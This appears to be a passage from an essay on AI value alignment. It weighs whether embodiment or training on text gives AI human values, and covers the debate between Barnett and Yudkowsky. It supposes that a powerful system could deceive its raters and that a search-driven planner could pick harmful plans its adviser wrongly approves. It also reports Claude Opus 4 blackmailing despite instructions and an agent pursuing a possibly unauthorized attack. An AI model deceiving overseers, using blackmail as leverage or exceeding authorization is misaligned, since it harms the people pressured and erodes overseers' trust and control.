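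A concept of harm that nearly matches the human one might be safe in a system that gives advice but dangerous in one that searches hard for the best plan. Suppose an AI compares 1,000 ways to cut costs at a chemical plant. A hundred of them would hurt people, and the AI uses its concept of harm to rule out 99 of those. If it picked at random from the remaining 901, the chance of a harmful plan would be about 0.1%. But it picks the cheapest. If the remaining harmful plan saves money by letting waste seep slowly into a well, it could easily be the cheapest, and then the AI will choose it every time.

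Cappelen and Dever argue only that AI could have alien concepts. They also note that people build these systems to tell apart things we care about, such as malignant and benign tumours, so the systems share some of our abilities. A system's lack of a body is one reason to suspect that its concepts differ from ours, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

### Would a body give a machine human values?

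The philosopher Michael Cannon, who with Müller criticized the risk argument for using two senses of intelligence, connects values to the body more directly. In *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, he treats alignment (getting an AI's values to match people's) as a problem of relevance. An AI that stopped climate change by eradicating humanity would solve the stated problem but ignore nearly everything that made it worth solving.

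Most researchers try to prevent this by stating the goal better. Stuart Russell proposes machines that start out uncertain about what people want, learn it from people's behaviour and allow people to switch them off. Cannon accepts that such a machine might act more cautiously, but says it would not necessarily come to understand more.

He turns to enactivism, a school of cognitive science that ties thinking to being alive. A living cell has to keep some substances in and push others out, or it will die. Some differences in its surroundings therefore matter to it, without anyone having given it a goal. From this he builds an argument:

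1. What a being values depends on what is relevant to it.
2. What is relevant to it depends on what kind of being it is.
3. So beings of a similar kind will have similar values.
4. So the way to align AI with people is to make it as much like a human being as possible.

On his account, that means an AI with a physical body, a place in natural and social surroundings, tools that extend what it can do, and a life it must work to keep going. If he is right, a disembodied AI lacks what it would need to see a problem as people do.

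Step 3 is too strong. Two starving people with one loaf agree about what is relevant, and may fight over the loaf because they agree. Cannon admits that similarity doesn't guarantee alignment, and mentions the nuclear weapons that humans have built to threaten one another. His remedy would also give a machine a life of its own to protect, and many sceptics find it reassuring that chatbots lack one. He adds that a more humanlike AI might lose the advantages of a tireless machine, leaving companies little reason to build it.

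Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, is more optimistic. He thinks that any AI with intelligence as broad as ours will need a body, or at least a convincing simulation of one, and that a body will place it under the same three conditions that produced human morality. Resources are limited, so beings with different goals must find some way to deal with one another. Nobody flourishes fully without cooperation. And everyone depends on shared tools, knowledge and culture, which come with rules about how to behave. He expects AI systems' values to vary no more than human values do.

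Human values vary a great deal, though, and Cruz says that people routinely do immoral things. His list of ways to settle a conflict over resources includes deception and "literal conflict" as well as sharing. His second condition is also least likely to hold for the systems people worry about most. He writes that a being able to satisfy all its desires alone would have no need to align its values with anyone's, and a very powerful AI might come close to being that self-sufficient.

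Animals are a further difficulty for the idea that having a body makes a creature friendly. In a comment on Rob Bensinger's *The genie knows but doesn't care*, a reader recalls not being very friendly to a wasp nest in the attic, and observes that people aren't friendly to most of the species they deal with. Wasps and people both have bodies, but they still compete for space. Cruz's favourite example is the dog, which is attentive to human feelings and at home in human society, though he acknowledges that people bred dogs intensively. Wolves have similar bodies and make poor pets, so selection probably did more than embodiment to make dogs friendly.

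Cruz also replies that an AI with goals too far from ours would not seem intelligent to us in the full sense. That may be true, but a system could do damage whether or not we called it intelligent. He also sets aside special-purpose machines that people build for immoral ends, which leaves out many of the cases that matter.

These objections show that a body isn't enough for shared values, but not that a system can get such values without one. A system without a body would need another source for them, and the most obvious candidate is what people have written.

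### Learning values from text

Human writing contains laws, sermons, apologies, advice columns and arguments about chores. A language model that learns to continue such text has to learn a lot about what people approve of, so a current chatbot is much less likely to lack a usable concept of harm. Even Nate Soares, who is very worried about AI, has said that language models don't raise one possible reason for concern, which is that humanity would be completely foreign to an AI. But the text also contains plenty of cruelty, and Bender and colleagues point out that it overrepresents privileged groups, so a model learns bad values along with good ones.

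In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used a thought experiment to explain why human values are hard to specify. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you ask a powerful device to get her far from the building's centre. The device could satisfy the request by throwing her out of a window. Yudkowsky then imagines that the device has a regret button and avoids any future in which you press it. It can still choose a future in which a flaming beam kills you before you can press the button.

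Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He separates three questions that people often confuse: whether an AI understands human values, whether people can get a usable account of those values from it, and whether it cares about them. His claim is about the second. An AI could understand values and keep silent or lie, but he argues that GPT-4 generally answered ethical questions reasonably, at close to an average person's level. He adds that it usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. He bases this on ordinary use of GPT-4 rather than a formal test, and he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about maximizing human value.

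Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks making an AI's beliefs accurate is straightforward in theory, but shaping its preferences is hard. Much of the later discussion was about who had said what in earlier years, which Barnett himself says matters far less than the current arguments.

### Knowing values and acting on them

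The worry in Bensinger's essay is about a "genie," a superintelligent machine that understands what its programmers meant but pursues the goal they gave it. As Barnett reads the essay, the genie cares about its goal exactly as written, so learning that its programmers meant something else gives it no reason to change.

A commenter on Bensinger's essay gives the example of a program that calculates the path of a tennis ball so that it can hit the ball back, but one wrong instruction makes it always move the racket away. Its calculations are correct, and making them more precise would only help it avoid the ball. People are in a similar position with respect to evolution. In a passage that Barnett quotes, MIRI notes that people who learn why sex evolved to be pleasurable do not decide that contraception is abhorrent.

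A language model differs from the genie because nobody writes its goal by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers often start with a copy of the pretrained model and train it to predict which answers people prefer. The copy's scores then guide the training of the final model. One reader of Barnett's post points out that this scoring model should contain what the pretrained model knew, so knowledge of human values can influence what the final model tends to do. Another reader asks how anyone can be confident that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. The question is fair, because critics who dismiss good behaviour as mere prediction should say what would count as caring.

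Barnett's critics also doubt that a good moral adviser solves the problem. A short piece of code could tell a powerful AI to ask GPT what is good, but one critic answered that equally short code could tell it to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up. Others replied that a stranger would be slow and would know little about the decision, while a language model could be part of the same system and share its information. They are right, but this difference doesn't address the chemical plant problem. A planner that needs its adviser's approval and searches for the highest-scoring plan will tend to find plans that the adviser wrongly approves.

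Training on human feedback has a related weakness. A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* accepts that GPT-4 typically carries out instructions as people intend. But a much more powerful system could earn better ratings by deceiving the people who rate it. If so, good behaviour from a weak system leaves it unclear whether the system cares about people or ratings, because either kind would behave the same way until deception earned better ratings. A sceptic about AI danger can reasonably object that this makes the worry hard to test, but VojtaKovarik, one of Barnett's readers, offers a test. He thinks current models already care about our preferences, though not robustly, and says he would change his mind if developers could make models that nobody can trick into breaking their rules, without relying on separate filters.

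Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that knowing a rule influences what models do but doesn't determine it. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed less often after a direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage, but still did so in more than a third of runs. Since the model had been given the rule in all of those runs, ignorance of what people wanted is unlikely to explain the remaining cases. At least one agent in the Hugging Face incident noted that the attack might be unauthorized and went ahead anyway. Neither case seems to stem from an alien concept of harm, so giving these systems bodies probably wouldn't have prevented them.
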